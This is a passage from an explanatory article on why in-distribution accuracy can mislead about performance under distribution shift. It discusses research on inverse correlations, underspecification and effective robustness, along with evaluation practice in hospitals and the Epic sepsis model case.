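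Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier researchers compared too narrow a selection of models and so missed cases where higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. They took ten networks that the tissue-slide dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy tended to do worse on the new hospital's slides. The differences in ID accuracy were small, but the pattern became obvious when the team added models trained to rely on different features from one another.

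The number of training passes caused most of this variation. When the team plotted all ten networks together using only the versions with ten passes, the reversal was no longer visible. Models with similar ID accuracy varied widely in OOD accuracy. A developer who compares several architectures, each trained for the same length of time, could therefore miss that stopping earlier would have helped.

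The team also found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets. One contained abstracts of research papers from a later period. Another was the set of bird photographs on artificial backgrounds, where a reversal is less surprising because the dataset's creators deliberately built in a misleading pattern. OODSelect found similar reversals inside datasets whose overall trend was positive. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) wrote in an earlier version of the paper that they didn't know how frequent inverse correlations are, and a handful of datasets popular in distribution-shift research isn't enough to estimate that frequency.

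They also point out that choosing models by ID accuracy hides evidence against doing so, because researchers who keep only the top-scoring models can't discover that a discarded one did better on OOD data.

Worst-group accuracy on ID data is not a safe substitute for testing on OOD data. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested text classifiers on a shift that changes only the link between source and label. About 20% of the training examples from one source and 80% from the other were positive, and these shares were swapped in the OOD test. Such a shift might happen if a clinic first supplies notes on patients whom doctors suspect of drug abuse, and later on all patients. Across five training runs on each of three datasets, ID worst-group accuracy did not reliably predict OOD worst-group accuracy. But five runs with the same settings differ little in ID accuracy, so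 a real correlation could easily go undetected.

Tan and colleagues found that even a developer who used the OOD results to choose when to stop training would not have obtained a version that came close to its ID performance. Changing the training data helped more. When they discarded examples until both sources had the same share of positives, average OOD worst-group accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.65. None of the more complicated methods they tested did as well.

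They recommend varying the strength of the link between source and label in steps before deployment. On their three main datasets, a linear fit to this strength explained 86% to 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy. An operator could therefore test a few strengths and estimate worst-group accuracy at the others.

### When ID scores are tied

Sometimes the ID score favours neither model. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ID data but behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by training 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the network's starting weights.

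| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be half a point apart on unaltered images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. The researchers found no clear correlation between accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy on any of the distortions. With 50 copies, they could have missed a weak correlation, but a developer who picked the copy with the highest accuracy on unaltered images would have done little better on distorted images than by picking at random.

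The team found the same problem in a classifier for diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions' AUCs varied more on this camera than on the standard test set, and the new camera's smaller sample could not easily explain the difference. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on each of four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one, so the random seed would determine which calibration a clinic with that camera got.

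D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these ties from cases where the wrong model has higher ID accuracy. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Because the marks predict cancer in the training data, a model that doesn't use them will have lower ID accuracy. The choice between filters A and B is similar, because B's ID accuracy is two points lower. In a tie, a developer can choose the model that does better on a second test and lose almost no accuracy on familiar data.

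The second test has to resemble the expected shift. Among the 50 copies, accuracy on one distortion didn't clearly predict accuracy on another either, so the copy that is most accurate on pixelated images may be no better than average on blurred ones.

### Effective robustness

When a trend does exist, it can serve as a baseline. A new model may have high OOD accuracy only because it is better at everything. Effective robustness, a term that Miller and colleagues take from earlier work by Taori and colleagues, measures how far a model is above or below the trend:

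effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy that the trend predicts from ID accuracy.

Suppose other message filters follow the line with a slope of 0.4, which predicts 76% OOD accuracy for A and 73% for B. Their actual accuracies are 60% and 85%, so A's effective robustness is −16 points and B's is +12. B therefore has an advantage over the other filters on unfamiliar messages, perhaps because of its training data.

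A model with positive effective robustness isn't necessarily worth using. Suppose a filter on the line has 96% ID accuracy and 76% OOD accuracy. If half of its answers are replaced with coin flips, its accuracies fall to 73% and 63%. The line predicts 60% OOD accuracy at 73% ID accuracy, so the filter has gained three points of effective robustness even though it is now less accurate on both distributions. Miller and colleagues describe this trick and recommend reporting ID and OOD accuracy together.

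### When the model with the larger drop is the better choice

A model can lose more accuracy under shift than another model and still be more accurate on the shifted data, as RAD-DINO was compared with CLIP on children's chest X-rays. If it is also more accurate on familiar data, its overall accuracy is higher whatever share of the data is OOD.

Unfamiliar inputs may also be rare. If an operator has good reason to expect well under 7.4% of inputs to be OOD, and the errors are equally harmful, A is the better filter.

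Another part of the system may catch the failures. Suppose an OOD detector sends 80% of unfamiliar messages to a reviewer who always judges them correctly. The system's accuracy on unfamiliar messages is then 92% with A and 97% with B. If we ignore the familiar messages that the detector also flags, A now has higher overall accuracy up to an OOD share of 29%. This benefit depends on the detector, though, and many detectors miss far more than a fifth of unfamiliar inputs.

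ID tests also have strengths. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on evaluation, reports that a decade of test-set reuse caused little or no overfitting to the particular test examples in several popular benchmarks. Higher scores on those benchmarks mostly reflected real improvement on data of the same kind.

### What evaluators do in practice

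These reasons can justify choosing A after looking at the OOD results. Many evaluators never see any.

Convention is one cause, and the evidence for it is good, at least for research up to 2021. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) examined 200 papers from leading conferences on language, computer vision and medical imaging. Of these, 195 evaluated a model, usually on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Most papers gave no error bars, and few gave separate results for different groups. The researchers suggest that these practices suit comparing learning algorithms, but they are much less informative for an application developer.

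Leaderboards strengthen the convention by ranking models on a single number, even when the differences are tiny. Liao and colleagues describe a machine translation leaderboard whose top two systems were 0.14 BLEU points apart, although changing how the score was calculated could move it by as much as 1.8 points.

Developers also tend to tune a model on data from the sources it was trained on. Even researchers who study shift do this. Tan and colleagues followed an established protocol and used worst-group accuracy on validation data to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. Teney and colleagues call selection by ID performance a common recommendation. If A and B were two settings of the same model, such tuning would pick A before anyone ran an OOD test.

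The lack of labels from the place of use is harder to fix than convention. Hospitals could in principle compare a model's predictions with their own patients' records, but this takes staff and money. The University of Minnesota reports that about 65% of the 2,425 American hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. According to Healthcare Dive, the tests used the hospitals' own data and were more common at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that had developed their own models. This fits the idea that resources are an obstacle, although richer hospitals may differ in other ways.

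Later figures are higher. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, used survey data from the American Hospital Association. According to Healthcare Dive's summary, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated its accuracy in 2024, 74% checked it for bias and 79% evaluated or monitored it after implementation. The increase may reflect better practice, different survey questions or both. These figures also don't show whether hospitals looked at subgroups or only at an average.

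An average often hides the problem. When A leads by 1.5 points on the test set with 2% OOD data, an evaluator who doesn't know which messages are unfamiliar has no reason to look further. This calculation doesn't show what evaluators do in practice, but Hutchinson and colleagues found a shortage of group results and error analyses, which suggests that few evaluators would notice.

Commercial incentives probably also matter, though this is conjecture. A vendor with a high score on its own data has little reason to pay for a test that might produce a lower one. A buyer who has already installed a model may be reluctant to find out that it works badly.

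### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the findings.

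The two sets of results differ because both the patients and the label changed between the developer's test and the hospital's. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins, based on billing codes. The model might therefore have done worse in the hospital's test even on the same patients.

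In a later study of nine hospitals, the Epic sepsis model also performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside validations. With a range that wide, a hospital could not have used a single figure from the developer to predict its own AUC.

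Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each health system can retrain on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems.

| Measure, by hospital visit | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
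| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Precision at 60% TPR | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at all four systems and at every threshold. All four had retrained it on local data, so the study can't separate the effect of the new design from that of the local data. The first version had used antibiotic orders as an input, which probably let it detect that a doctor already suspected an infection.

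The new AUCs leave out some of the hardest cases. The second version is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. When the researchers scored each prediction separately, instead of each hospital visit as a whole, the AUC over the full stay was 0.72 to 0.83.

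Thresholds still didn't transfer between health systems. On the model's 0-to-100 scale, the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied the higher threshold from elsewhere could miss many more patients than it expected. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients and to plan for false alarms. At the thresholds they used, between one in 21 and one in 35 alerts correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours.

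In August 2025, Epic said that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study. Nobody seems to have asked these organisations why they kept the first version. Retraining and testing a replacement takes work, and a hospital that has never measured the old model's performance on its own patients may see no reason to do it.
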